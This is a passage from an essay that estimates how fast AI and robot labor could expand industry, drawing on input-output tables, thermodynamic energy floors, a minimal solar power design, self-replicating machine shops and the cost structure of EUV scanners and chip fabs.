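A warehouse can move boxes with conveyors or with people pushing carts. As wages rose, owners bought more conveyors. Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage, which would make carts attractive again, with robots pushing them.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly firms respond to such a price change. If labor becomes cheaper relative to capital by a factor of f, a firm that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of labor to capital by a factor of f^σ. When σ is 0, each machine needs a fixed crew, so cheaper labor doesn't change the ratio. When σ is 1, the ratio rises by the same factor f, so labor and capital keep their shares of total cost.

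If machinery accounts for $40 of every $100 of a plant's cost and labor for $60, a fall in wages to 8 percent of their old level would cut the $100 to $45 with no redesign. Redesigning the plant to use more labor and less machinery would cut it to $32, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, which is close to common estimates for manufacturing. Because labor would be 12.5 times cheaper, the ratio of labor to machinery would rise by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12.5. The plant would produce the same output with 43 percent less machinery and twice as much labor.

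The method gives similar results for the whole economy. Half of all industries cut the machinery they need per unit of output by more than half, and half more than double their use of labor. Binder warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously. Economists estimated the elasticity from small changes in wages, and he applies it to a fall of more than 90 percent. The elasticity probably also differs between industries.

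An average elasticity can also obscure steps where no amount of labor can replace the equipment. The weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti uses a different elasticity, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, and they put it well below one. A plant might likewise replace half its machinery with robot labor and still need every furnace.

### Production methods since 1947

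We can check these extrapolations against old factories, which made steel with more workers and less machinery. The United States has published input-output tables since 1947, and the maximum growth rate they imply if labor is free has fallen by more than half over those seven decades. Manufacturers mostly progressed by replacing workers with machines, which raised both output per worker and the capital needed per ton of product. If labor costs almost nothing, a 1947 mill with fifty workers may be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five.

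Binder treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands that trade with each other, because the 1947 economy had no way to make robots or computer chips. The 2017 island makes the robots and computers for all five. The islands can also trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminum and electricity, but each must supply its own construction and business services. A 1972-type aluminum smelter therefore needs 1972-type construction and legal services.

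Of the 398 industries in the 2017 table, 97 make goods that Binder could compare with older ones. For some, he could use tons or kilowatt-hours. Others had changed in quality, and for a third group he had to compare inflation-adjusted sales, mostly between 1987 and 2017. The calculation sets a growth rate and tests whether any mix of the recipes can supply enough of every good to sustain it. If one can, it raises the rate and repeats the test until no mix works.

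The fastest mix uses mostly the oldest tables for heavy industrial goods and the 1987 table for most machinery. The table below gives the growth rates, all with plants running around the clock and shortened delays.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, robots in place of workers | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Also without what serves workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
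| All four changes, central assumption on durability | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| All four changes, durability at the estimated limits | 1.41 | 6 months |
| Old and new recipes, only goods compared by physical quantity, without what serves workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old and new recipes for all 97 goods, with three of the changes | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The last row leaves out substituting labor for machinery because the old recipes already include it. The row does include better management, which is the part of the combination Binder trusts least, and nobody knows whether plants differed as much in 1947 as they do now. His central range is 1 to 2 a year. The figure of 1.12 has the strongest evidence, and it is already well above 0.68.

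If waiting time counts as part of the cost, capital cost is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Raising the rate from 0.68 to 1.41 cuts that cost by about half, and raising it to 1.84 cuts it by 63 percent. That is a large saving for methods that need no invention, but it would not reduce the cost of a $20 billion plant to $200 million.

### Cheap design of specialized machines

All these estimates assume a choice among methods people have already designed. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that the real gain would come from automating the design of production machinery.

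In the essay's example, a product takes 1,000 motions to make. A builder could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots, each performing all the motions in turn. Or the product could move along a chain of 1,000 simple devices, each making a single motion. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot, the whole chain costs as much as ten robots. If the devices also move ten times as fast, the chain makes ten times as many products as the 1,000 robots do. Output per dollar of equipment is then 1,000 times higher.

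Mass production already works like this, and most of its machines look nothing like a person. Humanoid robots are slower, and their parts are expensive. One robot hand that Drexler mentions cost €110,000 in 2022. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also treats humanoids as a cautious benchmark, not the best way to automate a job.

Designing a chain of 1,000 devices and making their parts pays off only if the product sells in huge numbers. Drexler expects AI to take over the design work. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can already make one-off parts with little labor, as long as the designer sticks to shapes they can produce.

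Drexler later added the example, reported by the BBC, of a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. The robot's arm would have pushed the price to around $40,000, but the company says using AI in its engineering cut the cost to $1,000. This is one firm's account of a toy, and it is unclear how much of the saving an ordinary redesign would have achieved.

Once design is cheap, Drexler's advice is compatible with using more labor and less machinery, even though the two seem opposed. Robots that do varied work suit rare jobs, such as assembling a new production line, while specialized devices are better for motions repeated millions of times. Cheap design lowers the volume at which specialized devices are worth building. But the factor of 1,000 depends on assumed prices and speeds, and it applies only to moving things, not to equipment such as a kiln or a chemical reactor, which has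 no sequence of motions to divide up.

### Smaller machines

The engineer Carl Feynman proposes making the equipment smaller. His essay *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes an automated machine shop in a box one meter on each side. The box weighs about 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of their normal size. An AI in a distant data center runs them.

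Small machines are quick because their components travel shorter distances. If the cutting tool moves at the same speed, a machine at one-fifth scale finishes a part, also at one-fifth scale, in a fifth of the time. The part has 1/125 of the mass, so the machine processes 1/25 as much metal per hour. But the machine also has 1/125 of the mass, so each kilogram of machinery processes five times as much metal per hour as at full size.

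Feynman uses this to estimate how long the box would take to copy itself. He works out from the prices of machine tools that one machinist would need about a year to build a full-sized machine shop, and a professional machinist agreed. Working without rest makes the box four times as fast, its clumsiness doubles the time, and its size cuts the time to a fifth. The result is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The boxes could then build larger versions of themselves when someone needs larger products.

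Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle give the same reason in their book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which suggests that assembly time falls roughly in proportion to a machine's linear size. Living things gain somewhat less from being small. The book reports that their replication time grows with the fourth root of body mass. By that rule, a box with 1/125 of the mass would be 3.3 times as fast, rather than five times.

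Not every process speeds up. As a machine shrinks, its electric motors must take up a larger share of it, and ovens also scale down poorly. Molten steel loses heat through its surface, so a small batch cools too fast. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic meter, enough for about 100 boxes. The boxes would therefore depend on a full-sized steel mill, and each copy would also need about a kilogram of electronics, wire, abrasives and other parts from outside suppliers.

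Readers of the essay doubted that this last kilogram was a minor detail. One argued that a shop restricted to steel gives up carbide cutters and molded plastics, which manufacturers use because they are cheaper overall. Feynman answered that the shop could make and resharpen its own hardened steel cutters, and that he was trying to shorten the copying time, not match the efficiency of ordinary industry. Another reader had worked for a company that spent over a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Its machines often ran untended for six hours or more, but the company still needed people.

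The five weeks also cover only the machine shop. In Binder's tables, full-sized machine-tool makers need a month to produce all the machine tools their capacity depends on, including those at their suppliers. The economy as a whole needs most of a year to reproduce its capital, because it also has to copy its power plants, mines and buildings. Faster machine shops would shorten that time, but could not cut it to five weeks.

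### How much of this applies to fabs

A modern fab is already close to a plant without workers. Carriers on overhead rails move wafers from tool to tool, and people enter the cleanroom mainly to maintain the tools. Fabs also run day and night, so they have little to gain from longer hours.

If leaving out bathrooms, corridors and changing rooms cut the cost of the building by 10 percent, it would save about $500 million on a $20 billion fab, or 2.5 percent. People shed skin and fibers, so a fab that nobody enters might also need less air handling. If that cut the cost of services by a third, it would save about another $1 billion.

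Better management could matter more, because yields differ so much between companies. A fab that raised its yield from 50 percent to 90, roughly the reported gap between Samsung and TSMC, would need about 44 percent less plant per working chip. Only companies with low yields can gain that much. If the starting point is the price of a TSMC fab, the plant is already one of the best run in the world, and raising its yield from 90 percent to 100 would save a tenth.

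Designing for a shorter life probably saves less on chip tools than on ordinary buildings. Much of a scanner's price goes to extremely accurate mirrors and moving stages, which need that accuracy from the first day however long the owner plans to keep them. A short-lived fab would also need the same deep foundations and vibration-isolated floors as a long-lived one.

Robot labor cannot replace the tools, because hands cannot print a pattern a few dozen atoms wide, however many there are. Older recipes don't help a builder that wants a lot of computing power. Shrinking the tools does little to speed up many steps. For example, etching away a film takes as long in a small chamber as in a large one, because the time depends on the film's thickness.

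If chipmaking needs as small a share of the economy's physical capital as djbinder argues, these limits would barely slow the rest of the economy. For a builder that wants chips, the larger opportunity is in the factories that make chipmaking tools. ASML sells so few EUV scanners that a dedicated line of 1,000 single-motion devices would sit idle most of the time. A builder that needed several thousand scanners could keep such a line busy, if the devices were accurate enough to make the scanner's parts.

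## Minimum materials and energy

Binder's four changes would roughly halve the capital cost of industry using methods that people already know. A superintelligent builder could invent new methods that nobody can list in advance. But physics limits all of them, because factories and machines have mass, and turning ore, oil or sand into a kilogram of useful material takes a minimum amount of energy. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about how fast industry could grow if it came close to such limits.

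### The least energy a material needs

Embodied energy is the energy that industry uses to make a kilogram of a material, starting from its natural sources. The thermodynamic floor is the least energy that any process could use for the same job. Chemists call this floor the Gibbs free energy of synthesis and calculate it as

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

Here ΔH is the heat the reaction absorbs, T is the absolute temperature, and ΔS is the change in entropy, which is roughly the change in disorder. For example, splitting enough aluminum oxide to yield 54 grams of aluminum takes at least 1,582 kilojoules. The minimum is therefore 29 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of aluminum, or about 8 kilowatt-hours.

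Binder compared the two quantities for 123 materials. Most of the minimum energies are between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram. The table gives some of the values he uses.

| Material | Embodied energy today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic floor (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminum | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Silicon for power switches | 66 | 8 |
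| Thin film of aluminum oxide | 200 | 0.02 |

The middle column overstates industry's waste because it counts the fuel burned at power stations, where much of the energy escapes as heat before any electricity reaches the smelter. The best iron and aluminum plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Even perfect engineering could do little more than halve the energy used to make these metals.

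The theoretical minimum energy for producing copper is below zero because its ore contains sulfur, and turning that sulfur into sulfuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper takes. But miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and the crushing uses far more energy than the chemistry. Better engineering might reduce the energy needed to break the rock, but it could not increase the amount of copper in it.

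Making titanium also takes far more energy than the physical minimum, but for a different reason. Producers still use an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. Physics allows a much more efficient process, so this is the kind of problem superhuman engineering might solve. But titanium also shows that a large gap can persist despite decades of effort.

Saving energy can also make a plant more expensive. Getting closer to the minimum energy use usually takes extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, so a builder trying to minimize capital cost might choose to waste some energy.

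### A solar power system with as little material as possible

Industry can grow only as fast as its energy supply. The energy payback time is how long a power system takes to generate the energy that went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and produces 10 MJ a day, the payback time is ten days. If all that energy went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most a tenth per day, doubling about every seven days.

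Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. In Binder's model, an economy with today's mix of fuels could grow at up to 1.15 a year. If electricity replaced fossil fuels and all of it came from today's solar panels, the limit would fall to 0.48. The 1.15 limit is higher than the 0.88 he gives for redesigned plants, apparently because it leaves out construction delays.

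Binder therefore designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible and lasts only one year. The energy needed to make a kilogram of material differs by only a factor of ten or so across most of the materials in it, but layers can differ in thickness by far more, so making things thin is the main way to save energy.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter. Machines roll it out across the ground and fix it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a micrometer thick. The panel turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity under test conditions and delivers about 40 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. Plastic sheets account for about half of its embodied energy.

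Small converters raise the voltage, and aluminum lines on steel towers carry the power away. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. The table shows the embodied energy per watt of average power delivered 1,000 kilometers away.

| Part of the system | With today's processes (MJ per watt) | At the thermodynamic floor (MJ per watt) |
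|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Energy payback time | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The distance between the solar field and the factory affects the energy payback time more than the panels do. If the factory stood beside the field and ran only by day, the payback time would be 1.7 days with today's processes. Binder says not to take the precise figures too seriously, but he still considers ten days about right because the energy is spread over so many parts that an error in one would not change the total much.

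### Counting the factories

These payback times cover the materials but not the smelters, workshops and vehicles that produce the system. Binder adds these by calculating how long each plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminum smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, which embody 62 terajoules, so it breaks even in 16 days.

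In an economy growing at rate g, the average machine has been running for only 1/g days, so its products have to carry much more of its cost than they would over a long life. A plant with a breakeven time of b days raises the energy cost of its step by a factor of 1 + gb. Adding up all the steps gives

g(T + gS) = 1

T is the payback time without factories, and S is the sum, over all steps, of each step's share of T multiplied by its breakeven time. For the 1,000-kilometer system, T is 10.4 days and S is 154 square days. The growth rate g is then 0.054 a day, so the system doubles in 13 days instead of the 7 it would need if factories were free.

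Including the time to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Across the four designs Binder considers, with and without storage and long transmission lines, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain. Even without lighter factories, with as much capital per unit of output as today's industries have, the system would double in 32 days if there were no delays.

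The construction times are harder to accept. Claude estimated that most of the plants would take two to three weeks to build and the hottest furnaces up to five. The plant that makes silicon switches for the converters is a kind of fab, though much simpler than a leading-edge one, which Herbert Blaschitz says takes about 20 months to build in Taiwan. If the switch plant took that long and everything else went as planned, Binder's method would give a doubling time of about eight weeks instead of two. The system would still grow extremely fast, but a delay in one plant that accounts for about 1 percent of the direct energy would cut its growth rate by roughly three-quarters.

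The design also depends on technology that nobody has deployed at scale. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28 percent efficiency in the lab, but companies do not yet make them in bulk, and Binder's thin film has to survive a year outdoors. The battery needs a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. With simpler catalysts, the battery would return about 50 percent of the energy put into it rather than 55. The plan also assumes plentiful robot labor and factories placed close together.

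Raw materials would not limit the system at first. Known reserves of cesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, more than five times the world's current power use. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder thinks other designs could do without cesium. Tin would run short at about 1,000 terawatts.

Binder doubts that mining or smelting would slow growth much either. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and which he finds harder to analyze from first principles.

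### A scanner's price per kilogram

Adding up materials is a good way to estimate the embodied energy of a solar field, which is mostly in bulk materials such as steel, aluminum and plastic, but it is almost no help in estimating the price of a chipmaking machine.

An EUV scanner has 100,000 parts and weighs nearly 200 tons (about 180 tonnes), according to Intel's *EUV*. ASML's EUV sales were €11.6 billion in 2025, according to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, StatementDog's Chinese-language account of the company's results call. Divided among 48 machines, that is €242 million each, or about $280 million. Newer models cost more, so $300 million is a reasonable round figure. At that price, a scanner costs over $1,600 per kilogram.

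An electric car that weighs two tonnes and sells for $40,000 costs $20 per kilogram, including assembly, the battery and the dealer's margin. At that price per kilogram, the materials in a scanner would cost $3.6 million, or about 1 percent of the scanner's price.

Part of the difference is profit. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML sets prices by what a machine is worth to its customers, which it calls value-based pricing. At ASML's 2025 margin on its machines, a $300 million scanner costs about $140 million to make, and the bulk materials are still under 3 percent of that cost.

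Some of the materials in a scanner are much more refined than sheet steel, so $20 per kilogram may be too low for them. Single-crystal silicon wafer is an extreme case. *Environmental sustainability in basic research* (2023) reports that making 0.7 kilograms of it in Germany in 2005 took 4,850 MJ, or about 7,000 MJ per kilogram. If every kilogram of a scanner took that much energy, the whole machine would take about 350 gigawatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost $35 million, or 12 percent of the scanner's price.

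The rest of the price depends much more on precision. ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics* describes sensors that measure position 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometers, less than the width of a silicon atom. A kilogram of steel takes the same energy to produce whether it is used in a fence or in a frame that has to hold such sensors steady.

### Energy and purified materials in a wafer

A finished wafer also costs far more than the energy used to make it. *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography* (Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin, 2024) estimates the emissions from making one wafer of 3-nanometer chips, an advanced generation, using a computer model of a fab developed at imec, a Belgian chip research center. In a fab with equipment that destroys most of the waste gases, each wafer causes emissions equivalent to 1,420 kilograms of carbon dioxide,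 72 percent of which come from electricity use. The model assumes emissions of 0.509 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so each wafer needs about 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

Company data give a similar figure. In TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, 5.78 billion kilowatt-hours of renewable power make up 20.1 percent of the company's electricity, which implies a total of about 28.8 billion. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) puts TSMC's 2024 capacity at over 16 million wafers a year. Dividing the electricity by the capacity gives about 1,800 kilowatt-hours per wafer. This estimate mixes data from two years and includes many older chips, which need fewer steps, so an advanced wafer may well take more than 2,000.

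At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2,000 kilowatt-hours used to make an advanced wafer cost $200, little more than 1 percent of the wafer's $15,000 to $20,000 price. The plant costs far more per wafer. TSMC's 2022 plan for Arizona called for about $67,000 of capital for each wafer of annual capacity, or over $13,000 per wafer if the company spreads the cost over five years.

Purchased materials and waste treatment cause another 19 percent of the emissions. Even if all of those emissions came from generating electricity, that would add only about 530 kilowatt-hours, or $53. The $53 covers the energy used to make the materials but not their price, which also includes the cost of the plants that purify them.

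Fabs use around 300 chemicals, according to Interface's *The Semiconductor Emission Explorer* (2026). Gallagher and colleagues found that the cleaning steps consume mostly isopropyl alcohol and hydrogen peroxide, while the lithography steps mainly use developer. In *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing*, Rolin (2025) notes that fabs need far more chemicals than end up on the wafer. For an older, 28-nanometer wafer, he attributes about 10 percent of emissions to the blank silicon disc and 14 percent to other materials.

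*Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chipmaking uses over 85 percent of all non-radioactive elements. Many of them have to be much purer than other industries require. Silicon, for example, is purified in three stages. A furnace turns quartz into silicon that is 98 to 99 percent pure. A chemical reactor then turns that into polysilicon with about one foreign atom per billion. Finally, producers melt the polysilicon and slowly pull a single crystal from it, which reduces impurities to about one atom per hundred billion.

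At room temperature, the theoretical minimum energy for separating a 1 percent impurity from silicon is only about 0.005 MJ per kilogram, by the standard formula for the entropy of mixing. The German figure of 7,000 MJ is over a million times higher, although it also covers making the silicon from sand and slicing the wafers. Known processes use this much energy because of how they work, not because physics requires it, so a better process could in principle save nearly all of it.

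Binder's solar design may also understate the energy needed for high-purity silicon. He allows 66 MJ per kilogram for the silicon in the converters' switches. If that silicon took 7,000 MJ per kilogram, as the German wafer did, the payback time at 1,000 kilometers would rise from about 10 days to about 23, and the doubling time, before delays, from 13 days to about 20. This is a pessimistic case, since producers have probably become more efficient since 2005, and growth would still be very fast.

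The electricity needed to make a wafer can also fall. TSMC reports that its 3-nanometer process was 50 percent more energy-efficient in its second year of volume production, and it aims to double the efficiency of each new process within five years. But halving electricity use would save a fab's owner only about $100 per advanced wafer.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

The most speculative proposal is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly where the design requires. If it worked for a wide range of products, it might avoid much of the cost of purity and precision, because every part would come out exact. *The industrial explosion* treats nanotechnology as the last stage of industrial growth and suggests that machines might then double in number within days or weeks. It bases this on an analogy with animals,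 as fruit flies can double their population in days and rats in about six weeks. Binder leaves the technology out of his estimates but points out that it would still need energy, storage and power lines. One skeptic, who runs a company trying to develop it, argues that practical computer simulations handle the weak forces between molecules badly, and that some reactions that worked in simulation failed in the laboratory. He expects the work to take years of experiments, however intelligent the designer. His opponents reply that a superintelligence might find better approximations in existing data, or restrict itself to designs that are easier to predict. Estimates of capital cost should not rely on this technology, because nobody has built a working example.

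### What the floors limit

Thermodynamic floors matter most for an economy copying itself as fast as possible. They limit how quickly power stations, smelters and other heavy industry can multiply, and intelligence can't remove that limit. But if Binder is even roughly right, the limit still allows doubling in weeks, far faster than industry has ever grown.

The floors on materials and energy account for almost none of the price of a single fab. Making the reinforcing steel and concrete in Semiconductor Digest's example of a large fab takes about 600 gigawatt-hours with today's processes, about as much as a fab making 300,000 advanced wafers a year would use in a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this energy costs about $60 million, or 0.3 percent of the price of a $20 billion fab. Making the machines takes additional energy, but the scanner calculation suggests that its cost is also a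 small part of their price.

So physics does not rule out a fab that costs a hundredth of today's price, but that doesn't show that anyone could build one. Imec's model leaves out equipment manufacturing and fab construction, and energy use doesn't measure how hard it is to make a mirror that is smooth enough or a stage that stops in the right place. Making fabs cheap would require an easier way to make those parts, or a way to make chips without them.

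## Why chipmaking machines are expensive

The bulk materials in an EUV scanner account for only a few percent of what it costs to build. The rest goes to precision, or to the way a small number of firms achieve it today. Superhuman engineering can do little about the price if precision is inherently expensive, but it might lower the price a great deal if the expense comes from building a few dozen machines a year largely by hand. The scanner is the hardest test because it is the most expensive machine in a fab.

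A scanner projects a shrunken image of the mask onto the wafer. ASML's *Strategic report* gives the formula for the smallest feature it can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of that feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines printed in one exposure.

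ASML's immersion scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and a film of water under the lens raises their numerical aperture (NA). They can print lines about 38 nanometers wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometers. According to Guru3D's *Intel shares unboxing video*, the standard NXE scanners use EUV light to print 13-nanometer features, and the newer EXE scanners, which have a higher NA, use it to print 8-nanometer features.

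### Light, mirrors and moving stages

No lamp produces enough light at 13.5 nanometers. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a source that fires laser pulses at droplets of tin 60,000 times a second. Each droplet becomes a ball of plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off a burst of EUV light. Some of the tin lands on the mirror that collects the light, so the machine also has to keep it clean.

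Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine sends the light through a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of paired layers of molybdenum and silicon, each pair about 7 nanometers thick. A mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent is left after 11 mirrors.

Exposing a wafer takes little light. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter, the whole wafer receives 21 joules, or about two watts if the exposure takes ten seconds. The source has to emit hundreds of watts to deliver that. Much of its cost comes from this waste and from the need to run day and night. Both can change, and ASML has already cut the energy an EUV machine uses per wafer by 57 percent since 2018. It is aiming for another 30 to 40 percent within five to ten years.

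The mirrors have to be smooth because EUV light has a short wavelength. By a standard rule of optics, an image stays sharp only if the light waves arrive within about a fourteenth of a wavelength of their correct positions. That is just under 1 nanometer for EUV light, compared with 14 for 193-nanometer light. Stoeldraijer (2009), in a talk on ASML's first production-style EUV machines, reported a total error of less than 0.7 nanometers after final adjustment. Six mirrors form the image, and a bump on a mirror shifts the light by twice its height. If the mirrors contribute equally and their errors are independent, staying within 0.7 nanometers means each surface can be off by only 0.14 nanometers on average, which is less than the width of an atom. ASML gets its optics from one partner, Carl Zeiss SMT.

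The third job is to align each layer with the last one to within about a nanometer. The NXE:3800E, the current standard model, processes 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. In that time, it loads the wafer, measures it, and exposes about 90 separate areas, while the heavy stages carrying the mask and the wafer start and stop for each area. ASML says that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter at this scale. Silicon expands by 2.6 parts per million per degree, so warming a wafer by a thousandth of a degree stretches it by 0.8 nanometers from edge to edge.

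| Job | What makes it expensive | Set by physics | Open to better engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the light | High power, constant running, years of past research | The light each feature needs | Wasted energy, downtime |
| Forming the image | Surface tolerance, measurement, a single supplier | Errors below about 1 nanometer | Time and labor per mirror |
| Placing the layers | Fast sensors, heat control, alignment by hand | Thermal expansion, random vibration | Cost of sensors and assembly |

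### Photon noise

Even a perfect scanner would print some features wrongly, because light arrives in separate particles, or photons, at random. If a feature receives N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N, a relative variation of

√N / N = 1/√N

One EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a 193-nanometer photon, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimeter, about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometer. The table assumes that the light-sensitive coating absorbs a fifth of them and treats each feature as a square. The last column shows how far the worst of 80 billion features is likely to fall short, which is about 6.5 times the typical variation. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors.

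| Feature and light | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Photons absorbed | Typical variation | Worst of 80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 nm, DUV | 30 | 84,000 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 13 nm, EUV | 30 | 690 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 8 nm, EUV | 30 | 260 | 6.2% | 40% |
| 8 nm, EUV | 79 | 690 | 3.8% | 25% |

A feature that gets 40 percent too little light may not form at all. To make 8-nanometer features as reliable as 13-nanometer ones, the fab has to increase the dose of light by a factor of (13/8)², or about 2.6.

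A higher dose of light takes longer to deliver. If an NXE:3800E spends 10 of its 16 seconds per wafer on exposure, 2.6 times the dose would raise the total to about 33 seconds and halve the machine's output to 110 wafers an hour. The fab would then need twice as many scanners for the same output. ASML rates its latest EXE machine at 175 wafers an hour, but Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports 135 in acceptance tests. A difference in dose might also explain that gap.

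No design can avoid the randomness, but better coatings and brighter sources can make it less expensive. A coating that absorbs two-fifths of the photons would halve the dose needed, and a brighter source delivers the same dose sooner. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source that should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Photon noise sets a minimum amount of light for each feature, but the energy in that light costs very little, and the minimum does not determine the price of the machine that delivers it.

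### Building accuracy from less accurate machines

Engineers made the first EUV mirrors before any machine was accurate to a tenth of a nanometer. They could do this because repeatedly measuring and correcting a part can make it more accurate than the tools that shape it.

Nineteenth-century machinists made metal plates flat to within a micrometer, although neither their scrapers nor their hands were that accurate. They used three plates because two can fit together perfectly if one is hollow and the other is domed by the same amount, but three that fit each other in every pairing must be flat. A machinist rubbed the plates together with dye between them to find the high spots, scraped those down by hand and repeated the process.

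Mirror makers can do something similar with light and a beam of ions. An interferometer compares the light reflected from the mirror with a reference wave and produces a map of the bumps. The ion beam then wears each bump away. Even if the beam removes 10 percent too much or too little, the error on a 1-nanometer bump is only 0.1 nanometers.

If each round leaves a fraction r of the error, then after k rounds the error is

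eₖ = rᵏ × e₀

where e₀ is the error at the start. A mirror that starts out 100 nanometers off and keeps 30 percent of its error each time needs six rounds to get below 0.14 nanometers. If better control of the beam reduced r to 10 percent, three rounds would be enough.

The formula holds only until the error approaches the measurement error. Stoeldraijer's interferometer, which itself used 13.5-nanometer light, gave results repeatable to within 0.1 nanometers. Averaging many readings reduces random errors but not a fault that is the same in every reading. Finding such a fault takes either a separate check, such as rotating the mirror and measuring it again, or a better instrument. Someone then has to build that instrument and correct it the same way.

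The rounds must happen in sequence because each correction depends on the latest measurement. An AI could plan them better but couldn't skip them, because every mirror has different bumps. Working in sequence adds more to the production time than to the cost. A builder with enough beams and interferometers could polish a thousand mirrors at once in about the time it takes to polish one.

### Correcting hardware with software

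The same idea works in a finished scanner. ASML's measuring machines check the patterns on printed wafers, and its software calculates a correction for each later exposure. Lithography is the only step in a fab that handles each chip on the wafer separately, so it is the best place to correct errors, including some that other machines cause. Before production starts, other software distorts the pattern on the mask so that it prints correctly despite the blurring from the light.

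How far software correction could replace precise hardware depends on whether the errors repeat. Suppose a cheap stage lands 20 nanometers off target in the same way every time, with a further random error of 1 nanometer. If software removes 97 percent of the repeating error, 0.6 nanometers of it remain. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 1.2 nanometers, which is nearly good enough. A stage with no repeating error but a random error of 5 nanometers would be useless, because software could not correct that error.

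This suggests that a superhuman designer could accept looser tolerances on some parts, as long as those parts stayed stable. Bent rails and slightly misplaced sensors are easy to correct for. Vibration is harder to compensate for, and light scattered by a rough mirror cannot be recovered. The corrections also require motors precise enough to make them.

In an interview on its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) said that many of the upgrades it sells to speed up production are mainly software and need little machine time. But these upgrades improve scanners that are already extremely precise, and nobody has shown that software can turn a cheap machine into an EUV scanner.

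### Assembly, testing and yearly output

People still build the scanners. ASML has advertised a job, *NXE System Build Scanner Assembler*, for someone to install and align parts, then adjust and test the machine. Each scanner needs a large, well-equipped bay. In 2009, Stoeldraijer listed a megawatt of electrical power per bay, 52 cubic meters of cooling water an hour and a 13-ton crane that could move between four bays.

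ASML used to take 22 weeks to build and test an EUV machine and is cutting this to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The number of machines under construction equals the yearly output multiplied by the building time in years. At 65 machines a year and 22 weeks each, ASML would have about 28 in progress. With room for the same 28 machines and a building time of 15.5 weeks, it could make about 92 a year if suppliers delivered enough parts. Human managers expect to save this time without redesigning the machine from scratch.

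The machine then has to go to the customer's fab, which reassembles and calibrates it. Guru3D reported that Intel expected calibration of its first high-NA scanner to take several weeks to months.

The table shows ASML's output of standard NXE machines. The 2024 and 2025 figures are machines ASML counted in its sales, and the 2026 figure is the number it expects to ship. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts ASML's plans for the next two years into numbers of machines.

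| Year | NXE scanners | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | sold |
| 2025 | 44 | sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | expected |
| 2027 | 85 | planned |
| 2028 | 110 | under study in July 2026 |

ASML's output would grow two and a half times in three years, or about 36 percent a year, far short of doubling every year. In October 2026, the company said that even this planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that it was looking for ways to add more, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Faster machines will help somewhat. A model due in small quantities in 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one after its latest improvements.

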